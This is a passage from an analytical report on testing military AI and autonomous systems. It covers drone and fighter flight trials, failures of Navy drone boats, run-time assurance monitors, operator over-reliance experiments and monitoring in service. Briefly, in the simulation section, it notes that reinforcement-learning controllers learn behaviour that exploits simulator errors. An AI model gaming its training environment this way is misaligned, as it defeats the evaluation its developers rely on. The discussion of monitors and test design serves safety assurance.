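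A comparison on stored files can't show whether either version is good enough in service, because the files bypass much of the system. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model, when an opponent could also target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. In the laboratory, every frame reaches the drone tool complete and in order, but over a jammed link some frames arrive late or not at all. A model that passed every test may then draw accurate boxes on a late frame, after the tanks have moved.

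## Field and flight trials of autonomous systems

A drone whose model passed every laboratory test can still fail because of a jammed link, an icy wing or a loose cable. Field trials can reveal such failures because they test the whole system, including the sensors, radios, vehicle, weather, maintenance crews and the people giving orders. However, they produce small samples. The best-known flight trials of learned controllers, on a modified F-16 called the X-62A, consisted of 21 flights in about ten months.

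Vehicles that steer themselves need these trials more than the drone-camera tool does, because their outputs affect their later inputs. When the tool draws a bad box, the next frame does not change. If the model also steered the drone, a bad box could turn the drone towards the wrong field, and every later frame would come from there. Stored video contains only the frames recorded on the original route, so testers need a simulator or a real vehicle to test the steering.

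### From simulation to the open range

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends alternating between simulation and realistic exercises, starting with single components and building up to whole vehicles. Simulation covers many situations by simplifying them, while realistic exercises are slow, expensive and cover few. The stages below mostly follow the guidebook, but also include hardware-in-the-loop testing, which comes from common engineering practice.

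| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The decision software | Bad decisions, in up to trillions of scenarios |
| Processor in the loop | The software on its onboard computer | Decisions that come too late |
| Hardware in the loop | Also sensors, radios or controls, fed with artificial signals | Parts that don't work together |
| Surrogate vehicle | A different vehicle that engineers already understand well | Trouble with real wind, vibration and delay |
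| Live vehicle, simulated targets | The actual vehicle on a range | Behaviour in encounters too dangerous or costly to stage |
| Operational test | The vehicle, typical users and a realistic exercise | Whether a unit can do its mission |

Testers use results from the early stages to plan the later ones. If a system succeeds in light wind and fails in a gale across thousands of simulated runs, flying it in either condition will teach testers little, so they spend their flights on the winds in between. When a flight contradicts the simulation, they look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and rerun the large batch. This is efficient, but flights chosen for their difficulty don't give a success rate for ordinary use. Testers also won't discover that the simulator is wrong about easy conditions unless they occasionally fly in them.

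The guidebook uses the term "reality gap" for differences between a simulated environment and the real one. The gap is especially troublesome for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because training rewards anything that works in the simulator, including behavior that depends on the simulator's errors. If the simulator leaves out a delay of a tenth of a second between a command and the aircraft's response, a real jet rolling at 180 degrees a second will roll 18 degrees past the intended stopping point. The controller may then overcorrect and start to oscillate, although it flew perfectly in simulation.

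One remedy is domain randomisation, which the guidebook includes among its methods. Developers vary the delay, weight, wind and sensor noise between training runs, so that the controller has to cope with a range of simulated aircraft instead of one. This works if the real values lie within the ranges used in training. It can also make the controller overly cautious, and it does not address effects the developers did not anticipate.

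Another remedy is to test the software on a series of real vehicles. The guidebook's sequence starts with simple physics models, then moves to small drones, the X-62A, and finally the aircraft that will go into service. Each step puts a more expensive machine at risk, but only after the software has flown on a cheaper one.

### The X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA used it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme on AI for dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft.

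The agents first trained in simulation. Typically, an agent receives a reward for getting behind its opponent and a penalty for hitting the ground, and it repeats the fight until it wins reliably. In August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest that DARPA organised. That agent received the opponent's exact position at every moment, which real sensors do not provide.

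According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and made several flights over several days, less than three years after the agents had been flying only in simulation. The flights continued until September 2023 and totaled 21. During that period, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

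In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence in flight safety, then moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. Edwards Air Force Base says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents, but they never had to take over the flying, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

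The flights are good evidence that a controller trained largely in simulation can fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft, but much weaker evidence of how often such a controller would fail. Even if the pilots' record covers all 21 flights, the zero-failure rule gives 95 percent confidence only that at least 87 percent of similar flights would need no takeover. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not test a single system. For a version that flew three times without a takeover, the figure would be just 37 percent.

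The flights also did not establish that the AI fights better than a person. The Air Force and DARPA published no score, and the engagements involved one opponent within visual range. Real opponents would fire missiles from far away, jam radios and arrive in groups. The team had good reasons to begin with dogfights: they are difficult, pilots know them well and mistakes are obvious at once. But skill at dogfighting is little evidence that an agent can decide which aircraft to attack.

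The X-62A continued to fly as a test aircraft. Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall rode in its front seat on 2 May 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. His flight was a strong gesture of confidence, but it added only one flight to the statistical evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* describes a related project that put AI into three converted F-16s to collect data and teach pilots how autonomous software behaves. Both efforts were meant to reduce the risk for the drones the Air Force now intends to field.

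### Run-time assurance

The pilots in the X-62A were a backup for software that nobody could fully verify. A drone has no pilot aboard, and at 1,200 miles an hour a person on the ground would probably react too late. With run-time assurance, the backup is a second, simpler program that monitors the complex controller and takes over when the vehicle is about to leave safe limits.

Air Force F-16s have had a system of this kind since 2014 to protect human pilots, who sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of the ground. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system repeats these steps many times a second:

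1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and looks up the ground ahead on a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. In the recovery, the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
3. If that path clears the ground by more than a set margin, the system does nothing.
4. If the path is about to cut into the margin, the system flies the recovery and then hands control back.

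The height that a recovery uses up is roughly:

h = V × t × sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ) / [g(n − 1)]

where V is the speed, t the time needed to roll upright, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the strength of the pull in multiples of g. At 250 metres a second, with one second to roll and a pull of 5 g, a 30-degree dive uses about 340 metres and a 60-degree dive about 1,010. With a margin of 50 metres, the system would take over at about 390 metres in the shallower dive and 1,060 in the steeper one. It waits as long as it safely can, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them during ordinary low flying.

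A learned controller can replace the pilot without any change to these steps. The monitor needs no information about why the controller is diving. Engineers can verify the formula, the map and the recovery by conventional means.

A monitor that can rescue the aircraft from its controller's errors helps with failures that are too rare to test directly. Suppose a programme wants no more than one crash into the ground per 100,000 flights. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 flights without a crash. If the controller needs rescuing on at most one flight in 100, and the monitor fails in at most one rescue in 1,000, the combined rate is also at most one in 100,000. About 300 flights with no rescue would support the first figure, and about 3,000 successful rescues, most of them in simulation, would support the second. This calculation assumes that the two failures are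 independent. If the controller dives because the altimeter is wrong, and the monitor reads the same altimeter, the rescue will fail when it is needed.

The guidebook says that a programme with a validated monitor does not need such strong evidence for certification. That is reasonable for hazards that the monitor can measure, such as the ground or the edge of the range. It can't apply to whether the aircraft accomplishes its mission or attacks the right vehicle, because no simple formula describes a wrong target. The guidebook also acknowledges that defining a safe boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Unlike terrain, another aircraft may turn towards the drone during the recovery.

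A monitor also makes a trial harder to score. If it intervenes five times and the drone lands safely, the monitor worked but the controller failed five times. Testers need to log every intervention, or a safe flight will look like evidence that the controller is reliable.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take general directions from the fighters' pilots. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, or Fury, which first flew that October. Anduril stressed that its aircraft flew semi-autonomously on its first flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

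Each drone has two layers of software. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft in the air. Mission autonomy, the "AI pilot", chooses manoeuvres to carry out a human operator's directions and passes commands to the flight software. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft and requires a common interface, so that one company's software can run on another company's drone.

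In February 2026 the Air Force said that the mission autonomy companies Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had started semi-autonomous flight tests, Collins on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that a day after the Air Force named the two companies, Shield AI said it expected to begin "in the coming months". Defense One (2026) also reported that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together. This minor disagreement shows that outsiders can conclude little from a milestone announcement that doesn't include a count of flights.

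#### The April 2026 crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together and traced it to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and flights resumed on 20 May.

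The fault was in the flight software, and no public evidence implicates the AI pilot. The fault still matters for AI because run-time assurance relies on this kind of conventional software to recover the aircraft when the learned component behaves unsafely. A monitor using the same wrong weight would also miscalculate the recovery path. Simulation might not have caught the mistake if the simulated aircraft had the same wrong weight as the autopilot. Comparing the software's figures with a physical measurement of the loaded aircraft is a more direct check. General Atomics did not explain in its statement how the miscalculation arose, so it is unclear whether such a check would have prevented this crash.

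Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, echoed Hegseth's argument about risk. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as saying that the response justified accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The argument is fairly convincing in this case, because the crash destroyed a test aircraft over desert, and the programme found a cause and changed the software before any unit depended on the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that during the pause, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, who are not engineers or test pilots, flew several sorties with the YFQ-44A to practise deploying and maintaining it. Such trials can reveal problems with refuelling, spare parts or checklists that an engineering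 team would solve without noticing.

#### Production before the choice of software

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft on 17 June, four weeks after flights resumed and four months ahead of schedule. It plans to buy at least 150 by the end of the decade. Helfrich said the crash was not a factor in the decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

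Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are still competing to supply the mission software. Each received funding for a first six-month phase, and the Air Force intends to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This gives the companies a strong reason to listen to users, although the Air Force can collect some of the evidence for the payment decision, such as combat performance, only after fielding.

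Ordering the aircraft before the software is defensible if the airframe is mature and the software is easy to replace. But testers then learn little about the finished weapon from testing the airframe. Two aircraft and three software suppliers make six combinations. The common interface can ensure that a command to turn reaches either aircraft in the right format, but one aircraft may turn more tightly than the other. If each combination needed 59 trials of an important task without a failure, the total would be 354, and every substantial update would require more.

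Later trials moved closer to the intended use. In July 2026 a Fury struck a simulated target beyond line of sight in its first live-fire test. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in October an F-22 fighter pilot gave another Fury high-level directions in flight, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks the drone performed. Northrop Grumman's rival YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight the same month.

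Each event shows that the aircraft can do something at least once. To estimate how reliably it can do so, an outsider would need the number of attempts, the failures, the interventions by people or monitors, and the software version on each flight. The Air Force may well have all this information. It aims to have 500 combat-ready drones by 2032, so their reliability will soon matter to many pilots.

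### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy's trials with large groups of drone boats went worse. In May 2025 it was trying to launch 30 boats when those running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the incident that November. Personnel spent the night towing the boats ashore, finishing at nine the next morning, according to the account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a critical blog post. It is unclear how many boats failed. That account seems to imply all 30 did, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports more than a dozen.

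The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in its own follow-up report, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. Four sailors added warnings of a kind rarely found in such routine reports.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the surroundings, so a defined use should specify both the fallback and the surroundings. For a single boat in empty water, stopping is probably the right response to an instruction it can't accept. But a group of unlit or unresponsive boats drifting at night is a hazard to every vessel nearby, and the boats in this exercise did become a potential hazard to others.

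In a second incident, in July 2025, one drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The boats came from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, another test had ended with the captain of a support boat in the water. Testers running each boat alone might have recorded the stall as a harmless stop, and would not have seen that the other boat could fail to avoid one that stopped without warning.

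Boats launched together are not independent trials, because one bad instruction can stop them all. A successful launch of 30 boats is therefore closer to one success than to 30. Testers would learn more about the boat by testing one 30 times, on different days and with different instructions, but they can test the group only by launching all of it.

### Anduril's defence of failure

Other Anduril products had problems in 2025. A mechanical fault damaged a Fury's engine before a planned flight in August, and an interceptor drone crashed the same month and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests in November. The company replied that it tests constantly and that "we do fail … a lot". It described the reported incidents as a small fraction of the thousands of tests it runs each year and accused journalists of picking facts to suit a story, according to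 Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

Much of this is fair. A test programme without failures has probably avoided difficult conditions, and a company that expects bad publicity from every crash will be tempted to run easier tests. *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet*, a Defense Tech Signals newsletter critical of Anduril, also accepts that failure is part of testing, but objects that the company markets its products as ready for battle and then excuses their shortcomings as those of prototypes.

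The figure of thousands of tests is less persuasive because it probably combines many kinds of test, and a thousand successful bench tests would not make up for one failed fleet launch. A useful failure rate would be the share of attempted launches that failed with a stated version of the software.

The reply holds if, before a unit relies on the system, investigators find the cause, developers correct it, and testers repeat both the failed scenario and the earlier tests on the corrected version. The public record on the YFQ-42A comes close to meeting this standard. General Atomics named a cause, changed the software and resumed flying, but gave few details of the retest. For the Lattice boats, it is unclear whether the Navy repeated a launch of the same size with corrected software. If it did, the night of towing was an unpleasant but useful test. If it did not, and the next such launch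 takes place in a war, the Navy will begin that launch without knowing whether the fault has been fixed.

The Department's guidebook also limits the argument. It warns against a "fail fast" culture that leads to fragile solutions, and against "fly-fix-fly", in which engineers deal with safety failures only after they occur. Helfrich's phrase for the CCA programme, "failing forward", sounds close to both, but it is compatible with the guidebook if engineers first look for ways a trial could hurt someone and guard against them, then let the system fail in ways that lose only money and time. By that standard, an empty drone crashing in the desert is a tolerable way to learn, but an accident that puts a support-boat captain in the water is not.

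The guidebook allows for experiments, in which a team explores what a new system can do, accepts more technical risk and may change its criteria for success along the way. It separates these from certification. A company can't excuse a failed exercise as an experiment and then present a successful one as proof of readiness, because the criteria were equally flexible in both. Somebody has to write down beforehand whether a trial is an experiment or a certification test.

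Fast development also leaves little time to test each version. If a company updates its software every week and the Navy can stage one large launch a month, most versions will never go through a large launch, and the rest will go through only one.

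## Experiments with operators

The drone-camera tool's defined use leaves identification to an analyst, so testing the tool alone omits part of what a military unit will rely on. Tests should cover a person working with a system or, in a command post, a whole crew working with several systems. Officials often treat the person as the safeguard. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's trials of AI planning tools, said that a human would have to check the machines' plans "for the foreseeable future", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). How much such a check adds depends on which outputs the person accepts.

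### When a reviewer adds little

Suppose the tool draws 100 boxes, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an analyst reviews each one. An analyst who accepts 95 percent of the right boxes and 90 percent of the wrong ones passes on 76 right and 18 wrong. The share that is correct rises from 80 to 81 percent, but the analyst has rejected four real vehicles. An analyst who accepts the same share of right boxes but only 20 percent of the wrong ones passes on 76 right and 4 wrong, so 95 percent are correct.

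In general, if a is the share of right boxes that the analyst accepts and w the share of wrong ones, the review changes the odds that a box is right as follows:

odds after review = odds before review × (a / w)

The ratio a/w is about 1.06 for the first analyst and 4.75 for the second. Someone who accepts 99 percent of everything has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing, although the procedure still includes a human check. A reviewer who looks only at the boxes also can't find vehicles the tool missed.

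Over-reliance, or automation bias, means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a system's output when it deserves to be followed. Both have killed people. Over-reliance played a part in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system, in the account given by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

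Experimenters usually measure reliance by asking participants for an answer, showing them advice and then letting them change their answer. The share of wrong advice that participants follow measures over-reliance, and the share of right advice that they reject measures under-reliance. A trial needs both figures, because a participant who ignored all the advice would show no over-reliance.

### Human alone, AI alone and both together

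A full trial compares the analyst alone, the tool alone, and the analyst with the tool, the three arms that the government wanted Mystic Depot to test. Suppose 100 vehicles appear in a test video. The analyst alone finds 70 and reports 5 that aren't there. The tool alone finds 90 and reports 30 that aren't there. The analyst with the tool finds 85 and reports 10 that aren't there.

A trial without the middle arm would show that the tool helps the analyst find more vehicles, but not that the analyst discarded at least five vehicles the tool had found. The tool alone might be the better choice for searching recorded video, where a false box wastes a few seconds, but the analyst and tool together are probably better for reports that go straight to a commander.

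### An aircraft-recognition experiment in nine countries

The largest of these experiments on reliance, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

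Participants' probability of changing their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 percent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But a change of answer may be right or wrong, so these probabilities alone don't show over-reliance. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are better evidence. Of the changes that affected whether their answer was correct, only about half were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

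Some participants read that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still undergoing both. The first description made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to follow the algorithm, even though its advice was no more accurate. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI. An official who tells a unit that a tool has passed its tests may therefore make the unit check it less.

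The public also found the task very hard. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason why military personnel would perform such a task differently, but their later study found that future officers did.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure reliance, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

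The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. That is reasonable if such descriptions are accurate, but the ones in the experiment gave the cadets no information about the adviser's accuracy.

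The reported result on under-reliance is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and concluded that under-reliance was the more common fault. They say they analysed trials in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. Since the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, or about 262 of the cadets' expected 524 trials. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer, and to count cadets who kept that answer as having rejected the advice.

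For the same reason, the figures on over-reliance are probably too low, because people cannot switch to a wrong answer they have already given. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 10 percent of the time when the advice contradicted it, and civilians about 35 percent. The difference between the groups would then be larger than reported.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The cadets had studied military technology, but they also took the survey three years later, all attended an American academy, and scored 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. Their average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI was almost the same as the civilians', 0.61 against 0.59. A programme that only measures operators' stated trust in a tool could miss a large difference in how they use it.

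### The DASH trials

The Air Force has run trials that more closely resemble real work. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. Software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces. Crews then use the tools in a simulated fight. A later event, MASH, linked tools for three tasks.

| Event | Task | Speed and quantity | Quality |
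|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against a target or other object | Crews with tools decided seven times faster; the tools gave three times as many valid answers | Machine errors on par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's; one company's recommendations about 70 percent valid |
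| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action, which are detailed plans for a mission | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent viable, against 48 percent for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | By one captain's estimate, five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure released |

The tools are fast, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. The tool in DASH 2 was 120 times faster at producing a set of options, according to Claude's figures, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference in options per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the gain at sixteen-fold, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

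None of these figures measures how long a crew needs to check the options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. A crew that read all of them in that hour, about 300 per problem, would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their options, so in practice a crew would read only the top few. The share of those that are viable therefore matters more than the average for all 300.

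#### The 97 percent result

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account of DASH 3, gives the figures of 97 and 48 percent. The 97 percent is for the best of at least six tools and the 48 percent is for human performance in general, so the comparison favours the machines. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and Henley does not say who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

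Ohlund acknowledged other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The crews read about 20 pages of briefing, then worked from unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

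The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, and the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making weather-related mistakes, such as the DASH 2 plan to use an infrared-guided weapon under cloud.

The result still shows that a well-prepared tool can process a large amount of unfamiliar information better than a crew can in an hour, and a war would bring many unfamiliar problems. But the experiment tested crews and the tool separately. Crews using the tool might have caught the last 3 percent of bad plans or spoiled some good ones.

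#### Order, coaching and the missing arm

In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided and then faced similar scenarios with the tools being tested (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Whatever they learned in the unaided phase made the tools look better in the second. Starting half of the crews with the tools would have balanced out most of this effect.

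The crews also helped build the software they were testing. In DASH 2, developers often sat beside the battle managers and revised their software in response to comments. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that in MASH the operators were also the evaluators, with the developers directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but crews who have spent two weeks shaping a tool know its quirks and a typical unit won't, so an operational test would need a crew that had never met the developers.

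In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way. Another DASH in July 2026 compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools and changed the rules of engagement partway through, a realistic complication. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for this DASH.

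Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who leads the Air Force laboratory's part in the trials, predicted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. That may prove right, but the figures Frost cited measure speed and the number of recommendations, and they don't compare all three arms (people alone, machines alone and teams).

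### Brazilian image analysts and an offline language model

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes a Brazilian pilot study that compared four serving air force image analysts with a language model built for their job. The test had ten multiple-choice questions based on the manual the analysts use to identify radars and other electronic targets. The analysts could consult the manual. The model ran on a laptop with no outside connection and searched the same manual for relevant passages.

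The analysts and the system both scored 8 out of 10, but the analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes and the system 7.1. With only ten questions, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44 to 97 percent, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the two are equally good. The questions also covered antennas and electromagnetic waves in general, and someone who answers them well may still misidentify a radar in a photograph.

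The analysts then wrote a reconnaissance report without AI and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7, so there is clearly a workload for an assistant to reduce. Dantas and colleagues plan to add the AI-assisted condition. Their study had the right users and realistic hardware, which the much larger surveys lacked.

### From the experiment to combat

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the simulated fights in DASH 2 lasted 45 minutes, so neither can show how an analyst behaves in the seventh hour of a night watch. The cadets also received a little course credit for finishing, whatever their answers, and no lives depended on their being right. Higher stakes could make operators check more carefully, but they often come with time pressure, which tends to increase reliance on automation, so a tester can't simply adjust the survey results up or down for combat.

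The accuracy of the advice may matter even more. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was right half the time, and no army would knowingly field a tool that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Analysts who have seen 500 correct boxes in a row may be much worse than the cadets at spotting a wrong one.

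Over-reliance on a good tool is hard to measure because the tool makes few mistakes. Estimating the share of wrong boxes that analysts accept, to within ten percentage points, takes up to about 96 wrong boxes. If 2 percent of boxes are wrong, analysts must review about 4,800 boxes to see 96 wrong ones. Testers can shorten the trial by inserting false boxes, but analysts who see many mistakes become more suspicious than they would be in service. A reasonable compromise is to insert a few false boxes over a long trial and use many analysts.

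### Writing the operator into the defined use

The drone tool's defined use already specifies the user as a trained analyst with one video feed, but the experiments suggest making that row more exact. Training should include practice with both right and wrong boxes, and the analyst should pass a test on telling them apart. The row should also limit the length of a watch and the number of alerts per minute to what testers have tried. The launcher-finding tool described earlier produced 59 alerts in one search. If they arrived over ten minutes, the analyst would have about ten seconds for each, and a test result from analysts who had a minute for each would not apply.

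How much over-reliance is acceptable also depends on what happens after the analyst reports. An analyst who accepts one wrong box in five may be good enough if a second person re-examines the picture before anyone acts, but may be unacceptable if the report goes straight to a gun crew. Testers can't set a limit until they know how the unit intends to use the report.

A new version of the model can also change the operator's behaviour. Suppose the old version draws 10 wrong boxes in every 100 and analysts accept 3 of them. The new version draws only 5, but the analysts have learned to trust it and accept 4, so they send out more wrong reports than before. A regression test on stored images would show only that the model's errors had halved.

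## Systems in service: monitoring, retesting and investigated failures

A unit would notice those extra wrong reports only if somebody counted them after the new version entered service. Monitoring means recording what a fielded system does, comparing the results with those from testing, and acting on the differences. The 2020 principle implies monitoring because it extends assurance over the whole life cycle. But when federal auditors surveyed ten officials, three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project in service.

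### Logs and live inputs

For each box the drone-camera tool draws, a log should contain the picture, the confidence score, the alert threshold, the exact versions of the model and display software, and the time, place, altitude and weather. It should also contain the analyst's decision and the time taken to make it. If the data link is too slow for full video, a unit can keep everything locally for a few weeks and send testers a random sample. The sample has to include frames without boxes, because a log of boxes alone omits the vehicles the tool missed.

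The quickest check compares live inputs with the test data, and nobody needs to know the right answers to run it. Suppose testers flew 60 percent of their trials with visibility above 20 km, 30 percent between 10 and 20 km, and 10 percent between 5 and 10 km. In autumn the unit's own flights split 30, 30 and 40 percent. A common measure of the difference is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (liveₖ − testₖ) × ln(liveₖ / testₖ)

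where k runs over the three bands of visibility. Here it comes to 0.62. Banks, which use the index to check credit-scoring models, often treat anything above 0.25 as a serious shift. Every flight was within the defined use, so a simple check of limits would have raised no alarm.

A high index means that the average score from testing no longer applies, though the tool hasn't necessarily got worse. Testers should reweight the results for each band or fly more trials in haze. A low index can be falsely reassuring, because a good decoy looks like a tank and barely changes the statistics of the pictures.

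Whether a unit can monitor and retest an AI system in service depends partly on the contract. A programme with no right to its own logs can't check a vendor's claim that nothing has changed. GAO found that agencies often buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying outputs on an ongoing basis. It warned that accepting a vendor's offering without AI-specific terms may increase the risk of "model drift", or declining reliability. Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data and intellectual property rights and still wanted more training.

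### Errors, delays and alarms

Counting errors takes longer, because someone has to find out what was in the field. A second analyst may confirm it that afternoon, or a patrol may confirm it three weeks later, and sometimes no one ever does. If the tool draws 200 boxes a day and confirmation takes three weeks, it will have drawn 4,200 boxes before the unit learns which of the first day's were correct.

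A daily audit shortens the wait. Suppose 5 percent of boxes were wrong in testing, and a second analyst, who can't see the first one's decisions, now re-examines 100 random boxes each day. The unit could raise an alarm whenever the audit finds 10 or more wrong boxes. If nothing has changed, chance will cause a false alarm about once in 35 days. If the true share of wrong boxes has doubled to 10 percent, the alarm will sound after about two days on average. Raising the limit to 12 cuts false alarms to about one in 230 days, but the average delay grows to more than three days. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong box does and how many false alarms people will tolerate before ignoring them.

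A daily limit is poor at catching slow decline. Engineers often use a cumulative sum instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 7)

where xₜ is the number of wrong boxes in day t's audit and 7 lies roughly midway between the normal five and the worrying ten. Counts of 8, 9, 7, 9 and 9 would never trigger a limit of 10, but the sum climbs to 7 by the fifth day. With an alarm set at 6, the unit would start looking for the cause that day.

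Friendly vehicles can also be used to check the tool, since their own headquarters knows where they were. If the tool misses a third of a friendly convoy, something is wrong. Finding the whole convoy is weaker evidence that it can find enemy vehicles, which look different and whose crews try to hide them.

### Why a hit does not confirm an identification

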